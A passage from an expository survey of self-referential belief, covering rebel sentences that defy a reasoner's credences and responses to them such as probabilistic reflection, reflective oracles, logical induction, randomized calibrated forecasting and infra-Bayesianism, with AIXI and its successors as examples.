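The coin-tossing reasoner is also very unlike a working mathematician. *Bayesianism in Math*, a 2021 blog post, points out that such a reasoner doesn't need to look for proofs, and that learning a theorem can't change its credence in an undecided sentence. If it gives "Bob halts" a credence of 0.3 and then learns a theorem, conditioning divides 0.3 by the theorem's credence, which is already 1, so the credence stays at 0.3.

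**The all-knowing reasoner** gives credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. It is coherent, but arithmetic can't define it. Suppose there were a formula for "the all-knowing reasoner's credence in the sentence with code y is below 1/2". The diagonal lemma would give a rebel sentence in the language of arithmetic, which is true exactly when the reasoner's credence in it is below 1/2. If the rebel were true, its credence would be 1, so it would be false. If it were false, its credence would be 0, so it would be true. So there is no such formula. This is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences.

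The all-knowing reasoner never faces a rebel sentence, because its language can't describe the reasoner's credences. We could add a word for them, but that creates new sentences, including a new R, and we haven't said what credences these get. If we require the reasoner to be certain of every truth in the larger language, that includes truths about its own credences, so we are requiring introspection again and the contradiction returns.

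Campbell-Moore discusses a condition that looks much weaker than certainty of all truths but is just as strong. It requires the credence that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the credence that one of the numbers from 0 to n has it. A reasoner that is certain of PA gives credence 0 to "Bob halts at step n" for each particular n, because PA can prove that Bob has not halted by then. The limit for Bob is therefore 0, so the condition excludes the coin-tossing reasoner, which seems wrong to give "Bob halts" some positive credence.

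She cites a result by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir that credences meeting this condition amount to a probability distribution over structures whose numbers are the ordinary ones. If the language is only about arithmetic, there is just one such structure, so only the all-knowing reasoner's credences meet the condition. A coherent reasoner over PA that is definable in arithmetic must therefore, for some property, be certain that each individual number lacks it without being certain that every number does.

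### Why no program can be coherent and certain of PA

The one-number reasoner is the only computable one of the three, and it is useless for arithmetic. We can't improve on it very much. Suppose a program could calculate the credences of a coherent reasoner that is certain of PA's theorems. We could use it to build a list that settles every sentence:

1. Start with an empty list. At every stage, make sure that the reasoner has a positive credence that everything on the list is true.
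2. Take the next sentence p. The credence in "everything on the list, and p" and the credence in "everything on the list, and not p" add up to the credence in the list, so at least one of them is positive.
3. Calculate both to more and more decimal places until one is definitely above 0, and add p or its negation accordingly.

Step 3 always finishes. For instance, if the credence in the list is 0.004, one of the two is at least 0.002, and four decimal places are enough to show that it isn't 0.

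The finished list is consistent with PA, because if PA refuted some part of it, the credence in that part would be 0. We would therefore have a program that settles every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting PA, and Rosser's theorem rules this out. So there is no such reasoner. (Levin's result about completing PA at random suggests that letting the program toss coins wouldn't help.)

The same procedure proves something stronger if it starts with seven modest assumptions instead of an empty list. These include "x + 0 = x" and "x + 1 is never 0", and PA adds induction to them. If the reasoner has any positive credence that all seven are true, the procedure gives a program that settles every sentence without contradicting them, which is also impossible. A computable coherent reasoner must therefore be certain that at least one of the seven is false.

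Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that a rule no program can satisfy isn't a norm for real agents, because they can do no more than a Turing machine can. He thinks that most of the probabilities statisticians and philosophers use in practice are computable, which is compatible with the result above, since a program can easily calculate probabilities for coin tosses or the weather. But by his standard, nobody who accepts basic arithmetic has to be coherent about every sentence of arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a computable reasoner whose credences become coherent only in the limit, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers how it handles a new rebel sentence each day.

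### Caie's case for incoherence

So far we have kept coherence and given up introspection. In 2013 Caie argued that R gives a rational reasoner grounds to give up coherence, because incoherent credences can be more accurate.

Philosophers had used accuracy to defend coherence. The argument, due to Joyce, is that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones with a smaller error whatever the truth turns out to be. Suppose you have credence 0.5 in R and credence 1 in its negation. These add up to 1.5, so they are incoherent. We can compare them with two coherent pairs by adding up the squared errors on both sentences:

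| Credence in R | Credence in not-R | Total error if R is true | Total error if R is false | R is in fact | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | False | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | True | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.5 |

The second pair has a lower error than the first whether R is true or false, as Joyce argued it would. But if you move to the second pair, your credence in R falls below 0.5, which makes R true and raises your error to 1.125. Caie held that you should compare credences only by the error they would have if you adopted them.

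By that measure, the best credences you can have are 0.5 in R and 1 in not-R. We know from Ana's doors that the squared error on R is at least 0.25, and this pair achieves that minimum with no error on not-R. A coherent pair has errors of equal size on the two sentences, so its total squared error is at least 0.5. Caie concluded that rationality can require incoherent credences.

He made similar arguments about betting and calibration. *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* (Mahtani, 2014) explains the calibration argument. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had derived the probability axioms from the principle that credences are irrational if you can tell in advance that they can't be calibrated. Caie used a sentence about the credences of a woman called Annie to argue that this principle also has unwelcome results.

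In the betting version, a reasoner with credence q in R will pay q for a ticket worth 1 if R is true, and will also sell such a ticket for q. If q is 0.5 or more, R is false, so a bookmaker who knows q sells the reasoner a ticket and the reasoner loses q. If q is less than 0.5, R is true, so the bookmaker buys a ticket and the reasoner loses 1 − q. Either way, the reasoner loses at least 0.5. Campbell-Moore answers that the reasoner shouldn't bet here at the odds its credences suggest.

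### Replies to Caie

Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's rule has consequences that are hard to accept:

- It can rule out introspection. Take a sentence that is true exactly when your credence in it is 0.5 or less. The most accurate credence you can have in it is 0.5, which makes the sentence true. But you are then only 50 per cent confident that your credence is 0.5 or less.
- It can require different credences in logically equivalent sentences. If your credence in R is 0.5, R is false, so the rule tells you to give credence 0 to "R and R".
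- It can favour a negative credence, unless we forbid those separately. If a sentence is true exactly when your credence in it is between −0.25 and 0.5, the smallest error comes from a credence of −0.25.
- Its advice depends on how we measure error. Suppose S is true exactly when your credence in S is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.6 while your credence in not-S is at least 0.2. Squared error favours credences of 0.6 and 0.2 in S and not-S, with a total of 0.20 against 0.25 for credences of 0.5 and 0. If we add up the errors without squaring them, the totals are 0.6 and 0.5, and the second pair wins.

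The first consequence is a particular problem for Caie, because his other reason for giving up coherence was that it conflicts with introspection. If we give up coherence and follow his rule, introspection still fails.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed similar cases in which the outcome depends more smoothly on the belief. In one, a woman is up for promotion and her boss prefers people who lack confidence, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. If her credence is 0.5, the chance is also 0.5. Credences of 0.5 in promotion and 0.5 in its negation are coherent, and they have the smallest expected squared error of any pair she could adopt. Accuracy and coherence agree in this case even though her belief influences its own truth, so the conflict between them in R also depends on R's sharp threshold.

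Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, replying to Greaves, distinguish the accuracy of a state of belief from the accuracy of the act of adopting it. In their view, credences are good when they fit the world, and a credence is no better for having made the world fit it. Caie's rule evaluates the act. If we evaluate the state instead, we hold the truth of R fixed while we compare credences, and Joyce's argument works as before.

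Campbell-Moore agrees with them but shows that there are two ways to hold it fixed. Suppose your credences in R and not-R are currently 1/3 and 2/3.

**We can weight both possibilities by your current credences.** By this standard, your current credences have the smallest expected error, as any coherent credences would. But the standard is too lenient. Campbell-Moore imagines Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that her own credence in heads is 1. Her credences are coherent, so they meet the standard even though she is wrong about her own credence in heads.

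**We can instead use the truth value that R has now.** Your credence in R is below 1/2, so R is true, and the most accurate credences are 1 in R and 0 in not-R. If you adopt those, R becomes false, and the most accurate credences are 0 in R and 1 in not-R. Adopting those makes R true again, and you go back and forth forever.

So separating the state from the act protects the usual argument for coherence, but it doesn't settle what an introspective reasoner should believe about R. Campbell-Moore suggests replacing single numbers with ranges or sets of numbers, which can be stable. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment. Both proposals change the definition of a Bayesian, which requires a single number for every sentence. Reaber's objection to imprecise credences is also relevant, because the reasoner knows exactly what each credence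 would do and so isn't short of information about R.

### Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI

The two well-known candidates for a perfect Bayesian that learns from data are both uncomputable. Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, from the 1960s, is essentially the weighted average of computable forecasters described earlier. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an agent built on the same idea. It considers every computable way the world might respond to its actions, weights these possibilities as Solomonoff did, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

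They avoid the contradiction about R because their hypotheses are about sequences of data, not about sentences that describe their own credences. But a rebel can still read those credences. Suppose each new digit is 1 exactly when Solomonoff's predictor gives 1 a probability below 1/2. The predictor would learn this sequence if a program could generate it, but it never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2. So no program can generate the sequence, and the correct hypothesis isn't among those the predictor considers. More data can't fix this, because conditioning never raises a credence from 0.

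The predictor instead ends up treating the rebel as a fair coin. One of the forecasters in its average gives every digit a probability of 1/2, and so loses exactly a million bits on a million digits. The predictor loses at least as many, since it never gives the actual digit more than 1/2. If that forecaster's initial weight is 1/1,024, Sterkenburg's bound allows the predictor to lose at most ten bits more, however long the sequence. Its total loss from departing from 1/2 is therefore at most ten bits, so the probability it gives to the actual digit must approach 1/2. No one could make a better forecast if the rebel were reading it, but the predictor misses the simple rule that determines every digit.

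AIXI can learn to predict some rebels. Suppose it names one of two doors each morning and gets a reward if Ana uses that door, but Ana always takes the other one. "Ana takes the door I don't name" is a computable hypothesis about how the world responds to AIXI's actions. AIXI can learn this hypothesis and predict Ana perfectly, although it will never get a reward.

The difficulty arises when Ana reacts to something AIXI never outputs, such as the credence it has, after naming a door, that she will go left. If she goes left exactly when that credence is below 1/2, her behaviour is not a computable response to AIXI's actions, for the same reason that no program generates the rebel's digits. All of AIXI's hypotheses about her are then wrong.

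Agents that aren't rebels can also fall outside AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI considers only computable worlds but isn't computable itself, so when two copies of it play a game against each other, neither can in general include the other among its hypotheses.

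## Weaker definitions that survive the rebel

A coherent reasoner that knows exactly what its credences are cannot assign any credence to a rebel sentence. In 2013 four researchers showed that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner can know its credences to any desired precision, but not exactly. Other researchers have dealt with rebels by letting a forecaster randomize its answers, by requiring coherence only in the long run, or by replacing a single credence with a set of credences.

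### Knowing a credence to any precision

Let P(φ) be the reasoner's credence in a sentence φ, and suppose that the language has its own symbol for P, so that it contains sentences like "P(φ) is below 1/2". Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász required the following of every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.**

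This is the probabilistic reflection principle. If your credence in rain is 0.3, the principle makes you certain that this credence is between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.299999 and 0.300001. It doesn't make you certain that your credence is exactly 0.3, because each of these intervals contains other numbers. But you can't be far wrong about your credence, so you give credence 0 to "my credence in rain is at least 0.31".

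Now take the rebel sentence R, which is true exactly when P(R) is below 1/2.

- **If P(R) is 0.4**, the reasoner is certain that its credence is between 0.39 and 0.41. It is therefore certain of R, and its credence should have been 1.
- **If P(R) is 0.6**, it is certain that its credence is above 1/2. It is therefore certain that R is false, and its credence should have been 0.
- **If P(R) is 1/2**, it is certain that its credence is within a millionth of 1/2, but this doesn't tell it whether the credence is below 1/2. So it needn't be certain of R or of its negation.

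The same argument rules out every value except 1/2. The claim "my credence in R is below 1/2" is equivalent to R, so coherence requires a credence of 1/2 in that claim too. The claim is false, but the reasoner can't tell. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, uses a threshold of 30 per cent. The reasoner then believes its credence is almost exactly 30 per cent, with a 30 per cent chance of being slightly lower and a 70 per cent chance of being slightly higher.

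The coin-tossing reasoner also gives R a credence of 1/2 when R comes first in its order, but it is much more confused about its own credences. Its credence in R can only be 1, 0 or 1/2, depending on whether PA proves R, refutes it or does neither. If R were true, that credence would be below 1/2 and so would have to be 0. The reasoner therefore gives a credence of 1/2 to "my credence in R is 0", while a reasoner that obeys the reflection principle gives that statement a credence of 0.

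We can't strengthen the principle by changing "if" to "if and only if". *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a reader's guide to the 2013 draft, shows this with a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) is below 1. Under the stronger principle, P(G) would be below 1 exactly when the reasoner was certain that it was. Being certain of that is the same as being certain of G, so P(G) would be below 1 exactly when it equaled 1, which is a contradiction.

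### Why such credences exist

The existence proof relies on a fixed point of a rule. The rule takes any set of coherent credences, lists all the true statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about them, and returns every set of coherent credences that assigns probability 1 to each statement on the list. A set of credences is a fixed point if it is among the sets the rule returns for it. Such credences assign probability 1 to the true statements of this form about themselves, so they obey the reflection principle.

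For R alone, the rule looks like this:

| Starting credence in R | Returned under exact introspection | Returned under the reflection principle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The graph of the middle column is at height 1 until it drops to 0 at input 1/2, and it stays there. The diagonal line where output equals input passes through the gap without touching the graph. In the right-hand column, a vertical line fills the gap, and the diagonal crosses it at height 1/2.

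The full proof covers every sentence at once, so the graph has infinitely many dimensions. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem still guarantees a crossing, as long as the graph has no gaps of this kind and, whenever the rule returns two sets of credences, it also returns every mixture of them.

*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a symbol for credences that are nearly accurate about their own values.

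The proof doesn't tell us how to find these credences. No program could calculate them anyway, if the reasoner is certain of PA, because no program can calculate the credences of any coherent reasoner that is. The reasoner also can't be certain that it obeys the reflection principle. If it were certain of this and of its own coherence, it could argue:

1. Suppose R is true. Then my credence in R is below 1/2.
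2. By the reflection principle, I am certain that it is below 1/2, so I am certain of R.
3. My credence in R is then 1, which isn't below 1/2. So R is false.

The reasoner would have credence 0 in R, which would make R true, and the reflection principle would then make the reasoner certain of R. So, as with Löb's theorem, a reasoner can have a good property without being able to trust that it does. Yudkowsky hoped the result would help with the Löbian obstacle, but he wrote that this would require a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent.

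A comment on his announcement shows that the principle is also too weak to guide decisions. Let G be true exactly when the agent's credence in G is below 0.1. Its credence in G is then 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and option B pays 5, so A seems to be worth 9. But an agent that is sure to choose B has credence 0 in choosing A, and the principle hardly limits what it believes about G conditional on choosing A. It may believe that G would probably be true in that case, value A at less than 5, and choose B. Since it never chooses A, it never finds out that it was wrong.

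### An oracle that may answer at random

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions, which can include questions no program could answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider programs that can toss coins and ask an oracle questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may put questions to the oracle too, including questions about itself. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

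- If the probability is greater than p, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random and with any chance of a yes.

A rebel program queries a reflective oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if the oracle answers no. If the probability were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, and the rebel would never output 1. If it were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, and the rebel would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, which means the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that every reflective oracle must treat this rebel the same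 way.

Asking more questions doesn't help the rebel. Suppose it asks the same question twice, gets independent answers, and outputs 1 only if both are no. It then outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)², where x is the probability that the oracle says yes. This probability must still be 1/2 by the argument above, so x falls to about 0.29.

The rebel fails because it sees only the oracle's answers, not the chance x behind them. If a program could calculate x to within 1/3 for every question, a different rebel could succeed. It would calculate x for the question about itself, without asking the oracle, then output 0 if the result was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This rebel uses no randomness, so the oracle must answer the question about it with certainty, making x either 0 or 1. But the rebel outputs 0 if x is 1 and 1 if x is 0, so the oracle's answer is wrong either way. Therefore, no program can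 compute a reflective oracle.

Leike and his co-authors prove that a program can still approach a reflective oracle. For each number k, the program considers tables that give an approximate chance of a yes for each of the first k questions. It tests a table by running the programs in those questions for k steps, with the table in place of the oracle. If a table passes, the program tries to extend it to one more question. If no extension passes, it goes back and changes an earlier entry. Since there are finitely many tables of each size and at least one reflective oracle exists, the program revises each entry only finitely many times. As with guesses at the digits of Ω, nobody can tell when an entry has been revised for the last time.

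### Agents that model one another

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player One wins if the choices match, and Player Two wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with access to each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, both will run forever.

With a reflective oracle, each player can simply ask whether heads has a higher expected payoff than tails. Fallenstein and her co-authors turn this into a question the oracle can answer, using a program that outputs 1 with probability

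(payoff of heads − payoff of tails + 1) / 2,

which is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. Let s and t be the chances that Player One and Player Two play heads, and let a win be worth 1. For Player One, heads is worth t and tails is worth 1 − t, so the formula gives t. For Player Two it gives 1 − s. Player One therefore plays heads if t is above 1/2, and Player Two plays heads if s is below 1/2, which makes Player Two a rebel against Player One. If t were above 1/2, s would be 1, and then t would be 0. If t were below 1/2, s would be 0, and then t would be 1. So t is 1/2, and by similar reasoning so is s.

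These chances form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Any reflective oracle leads players like these to a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of such a game arises from some reflective oracle. The players' randomness comes from the oracle's answers, whereas game theorists usually assume that players can randomise.

Reflective oracles also solve AIXI's problem with copies of itself. A Bayesian agent has a "grain of truth" if it gives positive credence to what the other agents will actually do. This is hard to guarantee even in simple cases. Suppose each player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma thinks the other will cooperate until some particular day, or until somebody defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply to such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If the players also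 consider the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

Leike and colleagues let an agent consider every world that a coin-tossing program with a particular reflective oracle can generate. The weighted average of these worlds is also one of them, and a program with the same oracle can follow an optimal policy for that average. So the agent can consider worlds that contain other agents exactly like itself.

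Having a grain of truth doesn't ensure that agents play well. Suppose that in Matching Pennies, Player One always repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and Player Two always plays heads. Player Two wins only a third of the time and could win two-thirds of the time by always playing tails. But if its prior makes it nearly certain that any change will lead to zero reward forever, it will never switch. Leike and his co-authors show that Bayesian agents who don't know what game they are in can get stuck in this way. They can avoid this by Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current credences and acts for a while as if it were true.

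All the agents must also share one oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls this assumption critical and hard to justify for agents in the real world. Different reflective oracles can give different answers when a probability equals the threshold, so agents with different oracles might not predict each other correctly.

### Universal agents that predict their own actions

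Recent successors to AIXI predict their own actions, which might seem to allow a rebel. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues, 2023) defines one such agent, called Self-AIXI. AIXI plans by searching through its possible future actions, whereas Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions from its past behaviour. It estimates how much reward each available action would bring if it then went on to act as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI under certain assumptions, one of which is that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its own.

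Self-AIXI uses its predictions to estimate rewards and does not try to defy them. A world could still defy them, for example by giving a reward only when the agent takes an action to which it assigned a probability below 1/2. But that world would have to compute the agent's predictions, which no program can do when the agent considers every computable policy. The world is therefore not among the computable ones that the agent considers, so the theory excludes this rebel by assumption.

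*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of the world and has it predict its own actions along with its observations. The agents need to model other agents that are modelling them, and reflective oracles make this possible. The theory includes a rebel that queries the oracle and acts with probability 1/2, but not one that can read the probabilities of the oracle's answers.

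### Prices that no trader can exploit

The reasoner in *Logical Induction* is an ordinary program. Each day it publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, which serves as its credence in that sentence. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Meanwhile, another program slowly lists the theorems of PA.

Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to work out its orders on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't, where a loss or gain is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that fits the theorems listed so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

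Traders' orders must also change continuously with the price. Without this rule, a trader could exploit any set of prices. Let Rₙ be a rebel sentence for day n, true exactly when its own price on that day is below 1/2. Caie's bookmaker, who buys below 1/2 and sells otherwise, would make at least 0.5 every day. The continuity rule excludes him, because a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between. *Logical Induction* compares the rule to seeing prices with only finite precision.

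A continuous trader can still punish prices that stay away from 1/2:

1. The trader buys one share of Rₙ if its price is 0.4 or less, fewer shares as the price rises towards 0.5, and none from 0.5 upwards.
2. It buys only when the price is below 1/2, so every Rₙ it buys is true. PA proves this sooner or later, because working out a day's price is a finite calculation.
3. Each share therefore brings a profit of more than 0.5. The trader never holds more than one share in sentences that PA hasn't yet settled, so it can never be more than 0.5 down.
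4. If the price were 0.4 or less on infinitely many days, its profits would grow without limit.

The price of Rₙ must therefore stay above 0.4 from some day onwards. A trader who sells at high prices keeps it below 0.6 in the same way. The argument works for any pair of numbers either side of 1/2, so the price tends to 1/2 as n grows.

Each day's price is a definite fraction, so anyone who computes it can tell whether Rₙ is true. But the price eventually gets so close to 1/2 that no efficient, continuous trader can make a steady profit by guessing which side of 1/2 it will fall on. If we change the threshold to 0.8, the price tends to 0.8, and the running share of these sentences that are true repeatedly returns to about 80 per cent.

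### How a program can set the prices

The prices depend on the traders' orders, and the orders depend on the prices. The case of one sentence and one trader shows how a program can deal with this. A rule takes any price and adds the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, or subtracts the number it would sell. Results above 1 become 1, and results below 0 become 0. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the price, the rule has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, meaning a price that it leaves unchanged. At that price, the trader either doesn't trade, buys at 1 or sells at 0, so it can't make a profit.

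With many sentences, the program searches for fractions close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ on day n, and so at most 1 over all days. To handle every efficient trader at once, the program combines them into a single trading firm, with budgets that limit how much each can lose. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so the program only needs to set prices that the firm can't exploit.

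The reasoner also learns what its own credences are. If the price of a sentence is well inside some interval, the reasoner becomes nearly certain of this, with an error that shrinks to zero over a suitable sequence of sentences. It also learns to trust its future self, except where a rebel is involved. Let φ be true exactly when its price on some later day is below 0.5. Today, the reasoner gives φ a very low probability conditional on that price being exactly 0.5, because φ would then be false. If the condition is instead that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of roughly 0.5.

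A similar compromise applies to Gödel's second theorem. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, the reasoner becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols derives a contradiction from PA. But its credence in "PA is consistent" never approaches 1, because PA can't rule out non-standard numbers that might encode such a proof.

All of this holds only in the limit. On any particular day the prices can be incoherent, and *Logical Induction* offers no useful bound on how long they take to improve. It calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The result about rebels also covers only sentences about the price on a given day. It doesn't cover a sentence S that is true exactly when the price of S tends to a limit below 1/2. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes S, for the same reason that it doesn't settle the coin-tossing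 reasoner's rebel sentence. The limit is then strictly between 0 and 1, but the argument about traders doesn't apply, because no theorem settles what a share of S is worth.

### Forecasts drawn at random

Oakes and Dawid showed that no forecasting method is calibrated against weather that responds to each announced forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), showed that a forecaster can succeed if it draws each forecast at random and the weather can't respond to the draw. The weather may still depend on the forecaster's method, its whole record and the probability of drawing each forecast.

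In a simplified method of this kind, the forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each value it keeps a surplus, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the expected number. Suppose it has forecast 0.4 on ten days, of which seven were rainy, and 0.5 on twenty days, of which four were rainy. The surpluses are 7 − 4 = 3 and 4 − 10 = −6.

Each day the forecaster finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a surplus of zero or more and the higher with a surplus of zero or less. Such a pair always exists because the surplus for 0 can't be negative and the surplus for 1 can't be positive. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random, with the probability of each proportional to the size of the other's surplus. In the example, it says 0.4 with probability 6/9 and 0.5 with probability 3/9.

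We can measure the forecaster's overall error by adding the squares of the surpluses, which gives 9 + 36 = 45 for these two values.

| Today's weather | Average change in the total |
|---|---|
| Rain, whatever the forecast | +0.72 |
| Dry, whatever the forecast | +0.59 |
| Rain if the forecast is 0.4, dry if it is 0.5 | +4.72 |

In the first two rows, an improvement in one surplus mostly cancels the damage to the other, so over many days the surpluses stay small compared with the number of days. With values a tenth apart, the average size of a surplus is at most about 4 per cent of the number of days in the long run, and closer values make it smaller. The third row can occur only if the weather depends on the draw, and such weather can make both surpluses worse every day.

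Suppose it rains exactly on the days when the forecaster is more likely than not to announce a value below 0.5. The rain then depends on the probabilities the forecaster gives to each announcement, but not on which announcement is drawn. The forecaster settles into saying 0.4 and 0.5 about equally often, and it rains on about 45 per cent of the days with each forecast, which is as close to calibration as we could expect from values a tenth apart.

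Tossing coins also makes the sealed envelope safe from Ana, because knowing your method no longer tells her what you wrote. But a full rebel has access to the forecast itself, so Foster and Vohra's forecaster isn't safe from it. Calling the number the forecaster draws a credence is also odd, because it could draw 0.4 and then 0.5 on the same morning without learning anything about the weather in between.

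### Replacing a credence with a set

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy with Alexander Appel, addresses AIXI's other difficulty, that all its hypotheses about Ana are false if she reacts to its credences. In *Introduction to the Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), a hypothesis is instead a set of probability distributions, and can describe part of the world while leaving the rest open. For example, it can specify that Ana always leaves before seven but allow any probability from 0 to 1 that she goes left. This hypothesis can be true even if no program can predict which door she takes.

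The agent judges each act by the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set gives it. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if Ana goes left costs 0.4. The agent won't buy it, because in the worst case it loses 0.4. It also refuses a ticket on the right-hand door at the same price. But it will buy both together, since they cost 0.8 and one of them is sure to pay 1. (The full definition attaches a weight and a constant to each distribution, so that what the agent does after learning something agrees with what it planned to do.)

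If the agent must announce a single probability that Ana goes left, it chooses 0.5, which has the smallest worst-case squared error. No forecaster can do better against Ana, and the agent chooses 0.5 without knowing that she is a rebel.

The drawback of this approach is that it makes the agent cautious. If its set also allowed any probability for Ben, it would announce 0.5 for him too, although his habits make better forecasts possible. To make those forecasts, it needs a more specific hypothesis about Ben, which it can then learn from experience. Whether a program can carry out the calculations depends on which hypotheses the agent considers.

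Using a set of probabilities doesn't remove the conflict with introspection either. Ana could read the set and go left exactly when the lowest probability it gives to her going left is below 1/2. If the set runs from 0 to 1, she goes left, and an agent that knew its own set and her rule could work this out. But if the agent then replaced the set with certainty that she goes left, the lowest probability would be 1, and she would go right. The agent can keep the wide set, which contains the truth, only if it doesn't conclude that she goes left, even though a bystander could.

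The five constructions give up different things:

| Construction | What it gives up | Can a program compute it? | Verdict on the rebel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reflection | Exact knowledge of its own credences | No, if it is certain of PA | The rebel sentence has a credence of exactly 1/2 |
| Reflective oracle | A definite answer when a probability equals the threshold | No, but a program can approach one by revising its guesses | The rebel acts with probability 1/2 |
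| Logical induction | Coherence on any particular day | Yes | The price of each day's rebel sentence tends to 1/2 |
| Foster and Vohra's forecaster | A forecast that the rebel can see before it acts | Yes, with a source of random numbers | Nearly calibrated if the rebel can't see the draw, but not if it can |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A single credence for each statement | It depends on the hypotheses | Either act is possible, and 0.5 is the safest number to announce |
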